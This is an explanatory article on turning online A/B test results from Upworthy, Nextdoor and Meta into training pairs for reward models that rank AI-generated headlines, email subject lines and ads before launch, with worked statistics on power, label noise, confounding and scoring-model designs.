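# Using learned proxies from online experiments to rank generated content before launch

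## Live content experiments and why firms try to predict them

Publishers, social networks and advertisers often write several versions of a headline, an email subject line or an advertisement, show them to real users and keep the version that draws the most clicks. Since about 2023, some of these firms have also trained models on the records of these tests to score new text before any user sees it. The score is a proxy, a quantity measured or predicted in place of the one that matters, which here is how real people respond. Firms accept this proxy because language models now write candidate texts almost for free, while testing each one on a live audience is as expensive as ever.

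### How a headline test works

An A/B test is a live experiment that shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares how the groups behave. Each version is called a variant, or arm, and a test can have many more than two. Much of the public research uses tests from Upworthy, an American website that ran a test for every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports that editors wrote several headlines for each article, sometimes with different images. When a reader's browser requested a page, the site's software picked one version at random and placed it on the page as a link. Editors watched the tallies on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and chose a version for the whole site, usually the one in the lead.

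Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, the number of times the site showed the content. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces an Upworthy test of headlines for an article about gas drilling. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, a CTR of 0.56%. Another, which cast Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking, got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, or 1.24%. Lift is the relative difference between two variants, so the Yoko Ono headline had a lift of about 122% over the first, although the absolute gap was under 0.7 percentage points. A third headline got 19 clicks from 2,639 impressions, only four more clicks than the weakest version, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

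Random assignment lets an editor attribute a difference in response to the wording. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) shows how a correlation can mislead without it. Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, but adding errors would not reduce cancellations, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. Headline comparisons have the same problem when different people see the headlines at different times. This seems to have happened by accident at Upworthy from June 2013 to January 2014. According to Matias (2024), a web cache, which stores ready-made pages to handle bursts of visitors, probably served everyone one variant until the cached page expired, then served everyone the next. The fault put 22% of the tests in doubt, and the curators of the Upworthy archive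 now advise against drawing causal conclusions from them.

Ordinary click logs are confounded. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) points out that when a publisher only tracks how its headlines perform over months, time trends may have affected both the wording and the clicks. This is why old A/B tests are attractive as training data.

### Cheap writing, expensive testing

Firms test because their staff are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve, and they cite similar or lower success rates from Google, Netflix and others.

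A generator, the language model that writes the candidates, makes the guessing problem larger. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta's ad tool. A bookshop types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." and the tool offers a set of rewordings, with a button for more. The advertiser can run at most five versions.

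Fluent text does not always get more clicks. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users about posts that might interest them, and for years it used a post's opening words as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares one of these subject lines, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", with ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's line was more informative, but its click-through rate was 44% lower.

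A live test needs a lot of traffic to show which candidates work. The amount depends on the lift the firm hopes to detect, the significance level (the risk of finding a difference when none exists, usually set at 5%) and the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, usually set at 80%). *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule of thumb for the number of users per variant, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where δ is the smallest absolute difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a click rate p.

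Take a click rate of 1.5%, close to Upworthy's average, and a hoped-for lift of 10%, which would bring it to 1.65%. The rule of thumb gives about 105,000 impressions per variant. The fuller formula behind it lets each variant have its own variance, and uses the normal-distribution cut-offs 1.96 (for 5% significance) and 0.84 (for 80% power):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

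n = 7.84 × (0.01478 + 0.01623) / 0.0015² ≈ 108,000

Fifty variants therefore need about 5.4 million impressions. Because the difference enters as a square, halving the lift roughly quadruples the traffic:

| Lift to detect, from a 1.5% click rate | Impressions per variant | Impressions for fifty variants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,100 | 260,000 |
| 20% | 28,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 108,000 | 5.4 million |
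| 5% | 422,000 | 21 million |
| 1% | 10.4 million | 520 million |

These are minimum figures because they cover one comparison between two variants. When a firm wants the best of fifty, a mediocre variant is much more likely to come out on top by chance. The bottom row is realistic, since Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments, put typical lifts below 1%. Their estimate is largely about changes to a site's interface, and headlines can differ by far more, as the Yoko Ono case shows. Still, 520 million impressions is nearly as many as the 538 million Upworthy used for all 32,487 of its tests over 27 months.

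Upworthy did no such calculation in advance. Its average variant received 3,569 impressions, enough to reliably detect a lift of around 60% but not one much smaller. Giving each variant more impressions would have been difficult, because the site ran one experiment at a time and, by Ye and colleagues' count, tests already took up 22.9% of its traffic. News also goes stale within a day or two, so a slow test can finish after the article has stopped being relevant. A bandit, an experiment that shifts traffic towards the better variants while it runs, shows poor variants to fewer readers, but it still has to show every variant to some readers at the start.

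Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* that the bottleneck in advertising has moved from generating ads to evaluating them. Each extra candidate tested uses traffic, delays the decision and may show users weaker text.

### Scoring text before anyone sees it

A reward model scores content as a proxy for how real users would respond. Given the two subject lines about the Papillion petition, a good reward model would score the clumsy opening words higher, because it has learned from earlier emails what Nextdoor's users tend to open. It can score a line in a fraction of a second, without sending it to any users.

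The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 5, the generator writes five subject lines, the reward model scores them, and the firm sends the top one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the methods that developers use to train chat models, describes this as using the reward model to rerank text without changing the generator. The quality of the result depends on how accurate the scores are, and a larger N raises the chance of picking a text whose score is too high, which is one cause of over-optimisation.

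The whole process runs in a loop:

1. The firm gathers its past experiments, with the text of each variant, its impressions and its clicks.
2. Analysts turn them into training pairs. At Nextdoor, two groups of users received different subject lines for the same post, and the line with the higher CTR became the winner of the pair.
3. They train a scoring model on the pairs. It need not be large: Lee and colleagues started from a language model with about one billion parameters.
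4. The generator writes candidates, often from a human-written original. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, it writes five alternatives, receives them back in the order of their scores, and then writes five more.
5. The scoring model ranks the pool, and people may review the top of the list for anything unsuitable.
6. The firm either launches the highest-ranked text directly or admits a slate, a limited set of candidates, to a new live experiment.
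7. Users respond, and their clicks become data for the next round of training.

Each pair in step 2 comes from a single experiment because results also depend on conditions other than the content. An email to loyal customers in December may outperform one to lapsed customers in August, regardless of what is in either email. Lee and colleagues list audience, season, placement and campaign aim among the factors that shift the baseline, so they train on which version won under the same conditions rather than comparing raw rates across campaigns.

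Firms differ in how they handle step 6. Nextdoor used the reward model to choose the subject line that users received. Lee and colleagues use theirs to choose what to test, and leave the final choice to the live audience. A firm that launches the model's choice without testing it saves all the traffic in the table above but is exposed to all the model's errors.

### Clicks in place of ratings

Developers of chat models already use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, a language model produces outputs, human evaluators choose between pairs of them, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. A/B test results can replace the evaluators' choices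 with almost no other change to the method.

The data are quite different, though. An evaluator compares two answers, whereas a user in an A/B test sees one version, unaware of the other, and clicks or (far more often) doesn't. A preference appears only when the totals for the two groups are compared. Jiang and colleagues treat each impression as a small piece of human feedback, so that thousands of people have in effect rated each advertisement. Each rating is very weak evidence, because at a click rate of 1.5% more than 98 impressions in 100 end in no click, and a missing click need not mean dislike. Upworthy sometimes placed the headline under test at the bottom of a page, and some of the readers it counted never scrolled that far.

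Live experiments also record what users do rather than what they say they like. Jung and An (2026) base *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* on this difference, since a reader can dislike clickbait and still click it. In one of their Upworthy pairs, for an article about Batman and mental illness, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a CTR of 1.20%, while a version that named Batman and ended on a question had a CTR of 0.27%. A panel of raters seems unlikely to prefer the first version by more than four to one.

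A firm with a history of A/B tests also already has preference data, as a by-product of running its business. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the cost and complexity of collecting such data among the method's main difficulties. It also notes the need for judgments on text from the model being trained. Past tests don't remove this second difficulty, because they mostly compared sentences written by people, while the scoring model must judge sentences generated by a machine.

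### From subject lines to test slates

The published history is short. In December 2023, Nextdoor's engineers described a system that wrote email subject lines with ChatGPT and used a reward model trained on the company's own A/B tests. A 2024 follow-up, *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, discussed it alongside the network's other uses of language models. Also in 2024, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra trained a model on A/B tests to improve marketing emails, and Ye and colleagues proposed using predicted click rates as the starting point for a live experiment on headlines. Meta applied the idea to advertising. The text generator it released to advertisers in November 2023 imitated curated examples, but the successor it tested from February to April 2024, AdLlama, was trained to raise the score of a reward model built from past click rates. Jiang and colleagues described that work in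 July 2025. A year later Lee and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, reported on a system that uses the ranking method of Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra to choose which variants to test. Its largest test was an email experiment with fifty variants and 5.1 million recipients.

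## Turning experiment results into training pairs

A finished A/B test produces a small table with one row for each variant, showing its text, impressions and clicks. Most scoring models train on pairs of texts written for the same article, post or advertisement, with one labelled the winner and the other the loser. Converting the table into pairs takes very little code. Deciding which results to trust is harder, and it matters because a wrong label trains the model to score the weaker text higher.

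### From a results table to a labelled pair

The usual steps are these:

1. Group the rows by experiment, and check that the software really did assign visitors at random.
2. Keep only variants that differ in their text alone. Upworthy's editors often changed the image too, so Jung and An compare two headlines only if they appeared with the same image and lead paragraph.
3. Label the text with the higher CTR the winner. A test with k variants gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five variants give ten.
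4. Drop pairs that had too little traffic or too small a difference.
5. Put all the pairs from one experiment into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model can see a headline win in training and then meet the same headline in its exam. Jung and An also split by date, training on everything before October 2014 and testing on what came after.

Upworthy's gas-drilling test had three headlines, which make three pairs. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two headlines were equally good.

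| Winner and loser | Lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Yoko Ono" over "Last Chance" | 122% | 0.008 |
| "Yoko Ono" over "Un-Fracked" | 73% | 0.052 |
| "Un-Fracked" over "Last Chance" | 28% | 0.47 |

A minimum lift of 10% keeps all three pairs, including the last, which is based on four clicks. A threshold of p < 0.05 keeps only the first pair and narrowly excludes the second, even though its difference looks real.

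Comparing headlines across tests would give many more pairs, but most of them would be misleading. Ye and colleagues reproduce another Upworthy test in which "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay" had a CTR of 1.00% and lost to a headline with 2.89%. Its CTR was still higher than those of two of the three gas-drilling headlines. A model trained on raw CTRs would learn to rank it as better written than those two, even though the topic or the day's visitors could explain the whole difference.

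Upworthy's staff believed that the visitors changed a lot from day to day. If an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's admirers could briefly make up most of the people in whatever test was running, and the next day they would be gone. Within one test, all the variants share those visitors. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, add that the article, its thumbnail picture and the rest of the homepage also stay fixed, which controls for author, content and context. Whatever raises or lowers every variant's clicks alike has no effect on which one wins. (The Bradley–Terry loss, the usual way of training on such pairs, likewise depends only on the difference between two scores.)

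### The data at Nextdoor, Meta and Upworthy

Each of Nextdoor's pairs contains two subject lines for the same post, a rule-based line made of the post's opening words and a line written by ChatGPT. Zeng and colleagues divided the CTR of ChatGPT's line by the CTR of the rule-based line to get a lift ratio. They labeled ChatGPT's line the winner if the ratio was above 1.10 and the rule-based line the winner if it was below 0.90. They discarded pairs with ratios in between, along with posts that had been sent fewer than 300 times. About 50,000 examples remained, and ChatGPT's line was the winner in 40% of them.

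They also considered dropping pairs with nearly identical wording, but kept them. Two lines that differ only by an emoji or a trailing "..." show fairly directly what that detail does. Most pairs differ in many ways at once, so random assignment shows that one text beat the other without showing which words were responsible.

The weakness of the Nextdoor data is that every pair compares the opening words with a line from ChatGPT. A model can therefore be right 60% of the time just by recognising the source and always choosing the opening words. The data also has no pairs of two ChatGPT lines, although the model has to compare such lines when ChatGPT writes five candidates and the firm wants the best.

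Meta had far more data and filtered it less. Before it offered generated text, advertisers could submit several handwritten versions of an ad through a feature called Multiple Text Options. Jiang and colleagues took English-language ads from this feature with body text of 100 to 1,000 characters and at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook. They paired versions that had the same image, title and targeting and differed only in body text, which gave them about 7 million pairs. They compared the versions by click rate, although advertisers ultimately care more about purchases, because purchases are so rare that their rate is much noisier. They describe no minimum gap in click rate between the versions in a pair.

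Both companies later ran randomised experiments on their finished systems. Nextdoor compared the rule-based lines with ChatGPT's lines and with lines the reward model chose from the two. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a generator trained only by imitation. So neither company had to rely on the labels in its training pairs to find out whether its system worked.

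The public Upworthy archive holds 150,817 variants, with about 8.2 million clicks. Only a code for each image survives, so Ye and colleagues excluded the image tests and used 17,681 headline tests containing 77,245 headlines.

That openness helped expose the fault in Upworthy's randomisation. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, count 7,004 affected tests. Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, had alerted them to tests whose variants had suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. If 7,000 visitors are randomly assigned to two variants, a split as uneven as 3,700 to 3,300 almost never happens. The gas-drilling test looks normal by this standard, with 2,639, 2,675 and 2,734 impressions. Across tests, the imbalance varied with the hour of publication, which is consistent with a caching fault.

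The archive now has a column that marks the suspect tests, so they are easy to drop. According to Matias, seven teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without these tests, and no finding changed materially. This suggests that averages over thousands of tests are still reliable, since a faulty fifth of the data is unlikely to overturn them. But a scoring model trains on individual labels, and the repeated analyses don't show whether any particular label from the affected months is correct.

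### How often the better text loses

Even a flawless experiment can produce the wrong winner. Take two headlines with true click rates of 1.50% and 1.65%, a lift of 10%, and give each of them 3,500 impressions, close to Upworthy's average. On average the weaker one gets 52.5 clicks and the stronger one 57.75. The standard error, which measures how much the observed difference in rates would vary if the firm ran the test again and again, is

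√[(0.0150 × 0.9850 + 0.0165 × 0.9835) / 3,500] ≈ 0.0030

or 0.30 percentage points. The true difference is only 0.15 points, about half a standard error, and a normal curve puts the chance of staying on the right side of zero at about 69%. So the better headline wins only about 69% of the time. In nearly all the other cases the pair enters the training data backwards.

Four times the traffic would raise the figure to 84%, and the 108,000 impressions required by a proper power calculation would raise it above 99%. Meta's minimum of 2,000 impressions is not much stricter than Upworthy's practice. At a 3% click rate, roughly what Meta's advertisers get, a text with a 10% lift would beat its rival about 71% of the time at that minimum, though many ads presumably ran longer.

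Filtering improves the labels but discards data. For the same two headlines, with 3,500 impressions each, a normal approximation gives:

| Rule for keeping a pair | Pairs kept | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 69% |
| Lift ratio above 1.10 or below 0.90 (Nextdoor) | 64% | 77% |
| Difference significant at the 5% level (Jung and An) | 8% | 91% |

A margin filters out little noise unless each subject line goes to enough people. Nextdoor sends a post about 600 times on average. Suppose two subject lines have the same 5% click rate and each goes to 300 people. Each can expect 15 clicks. Chance alone would put the ratio of their click rates outside the range from 0.90 to 1.10 in roughly three of four such pairs, and the engineers would be training on winners picked at random.

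The significance rule gives cleaner labels but discards much more data. Jung and An began with the 27,616 tests in two of the archive's three releases and took at most one pair from each test, the one with the smallest p-value. After they removed the faulty period and applied their other conditions, 7,820 pairs remained. In the months they held out for evaluation, only 67% of the experiments had a qualifying pair.

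The pairs that pass a strict filter are also unusual, because large true differences pass far more often than small ones. The model therefore trains mostly on easy cases, while a firm choosing among five competent candidates needs help with hard ones. Small differences that do pass look bigger than they are. With 3,500 impressions each, the headlines at 1.50% and 1.65% would need an observed gap of about 0.58 percentage points to reach significance, nearly four times the true gap. This exaggeration is harmless if the training data record only the winner, but a model trained on the size of the gap would learn to overestimate it.

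Firms may not need to filter strictly. Chance errors affect good and bad texts equally, so over many pairs they weaken a real preference without reversing it. If shorter subject lines do get more clicks, they will still win more than half of their noisy comparisons. A large, loosely filtered dataset like Meta's may therefore be more useful than a small clean one. Zeng and colleagues tried different thresholds for the lift ratio and found that their best model was not sensitive to them.

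Firms can also avoid win-or-lose labels. Jung and An fit one of their models directly to impression and click counts, with a separate term for how appealing each article was to its readers. A lead of 19 clicks, such as the Yoko Ono headline's over "Last Chance", then counts for more than a lead of four, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a cut-off. The same model picked fewer winners when they gave it only wins and losses.

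### Logs without random assignment

More data does not correct errors that always go in the same direction, and ordinary logs contain many of them. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, formalize the problem using Y(x), the response a person would give if shown text x. A firm wants to know the average of Y(x) over its whole audience, but a log contains only the average response among people who read x, and those people may have chosen it. In their example, users of hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and more likely to rate them well, so the logged ratings of hateful text are higher than the whole audience would give. Random assignment makes the two averages equal, apart from chance, because nothing about a reader affects which text that reader gets.

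*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* shows how a model picks up such an error. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays score higher than answers posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. The study added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, leaving the scores unchanged, and trained two models on the result. The model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the one in seven expected for one day of the week. The model trained to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%.

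The same study used Upworthy's tests to estimate how much worse a model performs when a firm has only logs. It trained one model on pairs from the tests, and another on a simulated log that kept a single variant from each test with its click rate. On unseen pairs, the model trained on test pairs had an AUC of 0.82, and the one trained on the log had 0.74. (AUC measures how well a model separates winners from losers; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Some of that gap must come from the amount of data, since the simulated log contained only about 26% of the variants. Still, 0.74 is well above chance, so a firm that has never run an A/B test can learn something from its logs.

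Statistical corrections can recover more if the firm knows what is distorting its data. In a simulation with sports headlines, the outcome depended on both how positive the headline was and how popular the team was, and more popular teams tended to have gloomier headlines. A model trained on the raw outcomes wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, hardly better than the 0.48 of a model that only imitated existing headlines. Subtracting the estimated effect of popularity from the outcomes raised the average to 0.85. The simulation was an easy test of the method, because its author had built in the distortion and so knew what to correct.

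Lin and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of data. A model trained on a large log predicts how readers will respond, and a smaller randomised dataset corrects its average error. The estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong, as long as the firm knows how likely the experiment was to show each text. The experiment must also have had some chance of showing any text the generator might write. Lin and colleagues think this condition will rarely matter in practice. That seems optimistic for a case like Meta's, where a model trained only on human-written ads scores generated ones.

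### When the platform chooses who sees which text

Advertising platforms can introduce the same error into something that looks like an experiment. Meta holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and an ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how that person will respond. Two texts can get different predictions for the same person, so they end up with different audiences. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery. They imagine a landscaper who tests an ad about the beauty of native plants against one about saving water. The platform may show the water ad more often to people who comment on nature posts, but the landscaper sees only broad totals.

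Invented numbers show how this can reverse a label. Suppose that keen gardeners click on such ads four times as often as other people, and that the beauty ad does 10% better with both groups:

| | Beauty ad | Water ad |
|---|---|---|
| CTR among keen gardeners | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| CTR among everyone else | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Keen gardeners as a share of viewers | 30% | 50% |
| Overall CTR | 2.09% | 2.50% |

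The water ad wins because of its audience, so the training pair labels the better text as the loser. More traffic would only increase confidence in the wrong label.

This is common on Meta. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 of the platform's A/B tests. (Four of the five authors work for Meta.) They compared the audiences of the competing versions on 86 characteristics, 72 of which came from the numerical profile that Meta uses to target ads. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Only 0.16% of comparisons exceeded that threshold in tests of an ad against no ad, where the platform treats both groups alike until the last moment.

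Burtch and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw. An advertiser usually wants to know which campaign will do better once Meta delivers it, and the choice of audience is part of delivery. They also found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance. Many of the tests compared campaigns with different budgets, targeting or placement, and the imbalance was smaller in tests where such settings matched. It disappeared under their strictest conditions, but only three tests met those conditions, and a search over two years found just 17 more.

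AdLlama's 7 million pairs come from a different tool, so the 22% figure does not apply to them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR within a pair directly to the body text. Yet they describe no random assignment of viewers, and they write that Multiple Text Options "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging version. Such a tool may well show different texts to different people. It may also move traffic towards an early leader, so that a text that does badly at first by chance gets few further views and its recorded rate stays too low. The check that exposed Upworthy's fault would not help here, because the tool is meant to produce unequal traffic.

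The two texts in each of these pairs do share their image, title and targeting, and Burtch and colleagues found that matched settings make audiences more alike. The pairs are probably best treated as closely matched observational data, which is much better than a comparison of unrelated ads but weaker than Nextdoor's or Upworthy's randomised tests. The lack of randomisation may not matter much to Meta, because its system will deliver the next ad in the same way. A model that has learned which text does better with the audience Meta finds for it is therefore useful there. The same scores would be a worse guide to choosing an email subject line, because the email goes to everyone on the list.

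### Tests with only one version

A/A tests produce no training pairs because both groups see the same content. Firms run them to check their software and measure how much results vary by chance. For a headline with a click rate of 1.5% and 3,500 impressions in each group, about 60% of A/A tests would show a lift ratio outside Nextdoor's range of 0.90 to 1.10.

An A/A test does record how one text performed, and Shankar and Fiterau, in *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, look for a way to train on that. They divide single items into a high-click group and a low-click group, and push the model to score the first group higher as a whole. Let F₊(t) be the share of high-click items with scores of t or less, and F₋(t) the same share for low-click items. The condition is that for every s,

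∫₋∞ˢ F₊(t) dt ≤ ∫₋∞ˢ F₋(t) dt

Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance, which means that anyone who dislikes risk would rather draw a random score from the first group than from the second. The comparison is between groups, so individual items don't need to be paired.

The method loses the main protection of pairing, because a popular article or a busy news day can put an item in the high-click group. Unpaired data also constrain the model less, so Shankar and Fiterau add an extra penalty to keep it close to where it started. They had no real A/A tests, so they simulated them from a public set of headline experiments by keeping one randomly chosen headline from some tests and hiding the others. When few complete tests remained, adding the single headlines raised accuracy by almost five percentage points. BERT, a much smaller language model, gained little.

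## How pointwise and pairwise scoring models work

The word "pairwise" has two meanings in this field. Jiang and colleagues at Meta call their reward model pairwise because they trained it on pairs, although it scores one ad at a time. Zeng and colleagues at Nextdoor use the word for a model that takes two subject lines as input and picks one. Both companies also tried a pointwise model, which is trained on single items and their outcomes.

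| | Pointwise model | Pairwise-trained scorer | Pairwise comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | One text with its click rate or a yes-or-no label | A winner and a loser, read separately | A winner and a loser in one prompt |
| Input when ranking | One text | One text | Two texts |
| Output | A click rate, or the log probability of "yes" | A number without a unit | "a" or "b", with a probability |
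| Loss | Squared error or cross-entropy | Bradley–Terry loss | Cross-entropy on the letter |
| Ranking m candidates | m calls, then sort | m calls, then sort | A tournament of at least m − 1 calls |

### How each design learns

The simplest pointwise model is a regression. Each training example pairs one text with its click-through rate (CTR), and training typically reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual rates. Jiang and colleagues tried such a model but dropped it because it was worse at ordering similar ads.

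Nextdoor's pointwise model also processes one text at a time, but the engineers trained it on winners and losers reused from their A/B tests instead of on click rates. The correct answer is "Yes" for a winning line and "No" for a losing one. The loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A new line's score is the log probability of "yes", so a line with a 60% probability (−0.51) ranks above one with 50% (−0.69). Because a language model can respond with any word, the engineers also artificially raised the likelihood of "yes" and "no" when running it.

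For a pairwise-trained scorer, engineers usually start from a language model and add a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. They run it separately on the winner and the loser of a pair to get two scores, s_w and s_l. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap into a probability:

P(winner beats loser) = σ(s_w − s_l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_w − s_l))

The pairwise loss is −log σ(s_w − s_l), where s_w and s_l are the model's scores for the winner and loser, and σ(s_w − s_l) is the probability it assigns to the winner being better. With equal scores, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is 0.3 higher, the probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.55. If it is 0.3 lower, the loss is 0.85.

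Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong result. That probability is 0.43 when the winner leads by 0.3, 0.57 when it trails by 0.3, and under 0.05 when it leads by 3. Training therefore changes scores most for the pairs that the model gets wrong, which include many of the pairs with wrong labels. After training, the model scores each candidate separately, so scoring five candidates takes five calls.

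A comparator reads both texts together, whereas a scorer gives each text a number without reference to the other. The comparator's answer can therefore depend on any feature of the pair. If two subject lines differ only by an emoji, for example, it can respond directly to the emoji. Jung and An's comparator receives two headlines and the question of which got the higher click rate, and it is trained with a cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. Zeng and colleagues also give the Bradley–Terry formula for their comparator, but the design doesn't enforce it.

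The same format can hold more than two texts. Jung and An gave another model up to eight headlines from one test, each labelled with a letter, and trained it to assign each letter a probability proportional to its headline's click rate. For Upworthy's gas-drilling test, the target probabilities would be 49% for "Yoko Ono", 29% for "Un-Fracked" and 22% for "Last Chance".

### Why the context cancels

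The main argument for training on pairs is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that the response R to text y in context x is the sum of a context term and a text term:

R(x, y) = c(x) + s(y)

For two texts from the same experiment,

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = [c(x) + s(y₁)] − [c(x) + s(y₂)] = s(y₁) − s(y₂)

The context term disappears however large it is, and nobody has to measure it.

Take two invented email campaigns, each with two versions:

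| | Version A | Version B | Campaign average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Lapsed customers | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.15% |

A pointwise model that had learned only the campaign averages would predict 4.2% for both loyal emails and 1.15% for both lapsed ones. The average of all four rates is 2.675%, and their squared distances from it add up to 9.43. The model's squared errors add up to 0.125, so it explains 1 − 0.125/9.43, or 98.7%, of the variance. That would normally be considered an excellent fit for a regression, but the model can't rank the two versions of each email because it gives them the same score.

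A measure based on order reveals the problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among generated texts, gives a reward model a full penalty for reversing a pair and half a penalty for scoring two texts equally when one is better. The model of campaign averages gets half a penalty on both pairs, which is the average penalty for guessing at random.

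With unlimited data, a regression would eventually learn the missing 1.3%. In real tests, sampling noise obscures most of it, because a 4% click rate measured over 3,500 impressions has a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, while each loyal email differs from its campaign's average by only 0.2 points.

Worse, any phrase that identifies the campaign greatly improves the regression's fit. An opening line used in every email to loyal customers would score highly wherever it appeared, much as "Happy Monday!" misled the model in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*.

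The algebra assumes that the effects of context and text add up. Version B raises the raw click rate by 0.4 percentage points with loyal customers and 0.3 with lapsed ones, but the relative lifts are 10% and 30%. Contexts probably multiply click rates more than they add to them, so log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of clicks to non-clicks, are a safer scale. The gains in log-odds are 0.10 and 0.27. A label that records only the winner is the same whichever scale is used, because B wins on all of them.

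Comparing two texts in the same context doesn't remove the effect of context when it differs between the texts. "Ends tonight" may beat a plainer subject line during a sale and lose to it in a monthly newsletter. Meta's scorer can learn some of this because it takes a prompt x as input along with the ad text y. Any part of its score that depends only on x still cancels when two texts for the same prompt are compared.

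### Removing the context without pairs

A pointwise model can get the same protection if its loss compares texts only within their own experiment. The easiest method is to subtract each experiment's average from its targets before training. The targets for the loyal emails become −0.2 and +0.2, and those for the lapsed emails −0.15 and +0.15, so identifying the campaign no longer helps predict them. Jung and An did this with log-odds when they adapted the regression of Ye and colleagues.

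In their count-based model, αᵢ is the appeal term for the article in experiment i, and the predicted click rate for headline h is

r = σ(αᵢ + ℓ(h))

where ℓ(h) measures how strongly the language model favours the answer "click" over "skip" after reading that headline alone. During training, the software sets αᵢ so that the predicted clicks for the whole experiment equal the actual total. A popular article gets a high αᵢ, and its headlines get no credit for the popularity.

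This turns out to be almost the same calculation as Bradley–Terry. When click rates are low, r is close to e^(αᵢ + ℓ(h)). Consider two headlines with n impressions each and C clicks in total. Matching the total requires

n × e^αᵢ × (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = C

so the share of clicks that the model expects for headline 1 is

n × e^αᵢ × e^ℓ₁ / C = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

Removing the appeal term leaves the Bradley–Terry formula, but the probability now refers to a single click rather than the result of the whole test. For the lapsed customers, version B should receive 1.3/2.3, or 56.5%, of the clicks. The gap ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is about 0.26, the logarithm of 1.3, so the analyst can calculate the 30% lift directly from the scores.

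So the cancellation depends little on whether a model reads one text or two. Nextdoor's yes-or-no model also gets part of the benefit. Each post contributes one "Yes" and one "No", so knowing that a post is popular doesn't help predict either label.

### Scoring a change to an existing text

Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) gave the scorer a second text to read. Their model takes a reference text M and a possible replacement, and scores the replacement as a change to the reference. Lee and colleagues use the same component. For training, they take three texts from one experiment, a weak one (L), a middling one (M) and a strong one (H), and train the model to prefer changing M into H over changing M into L:

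P(H beats L, given M) = σ(s(H; M) − s(L; M))

In the gas-drilling test, "Un-Fracked" is the middle headline, so the model should score replacing it with "Yoko Ono" higher than replacing it with "Last Chance". A test with five variants contains ten such sets of three, but Nextdoor's tests contain none because each has only two subject lines.

This model reads two texts but scores one candidate at a time. Each prompt contains either H or L, never both, along with M, which serves only as a starting point. To rank five alternatives to an existing email, the firm makes five calls and sorts the scores.

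The design suits marketers, who normally have a draft they want to improve. Kevin Lee, who co-wrote both papers, describes the 2024 model as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes an existing text and returns a better one. The draft also contains information about the product and the audience, so the same replacement can score well against one draft and badly against another.

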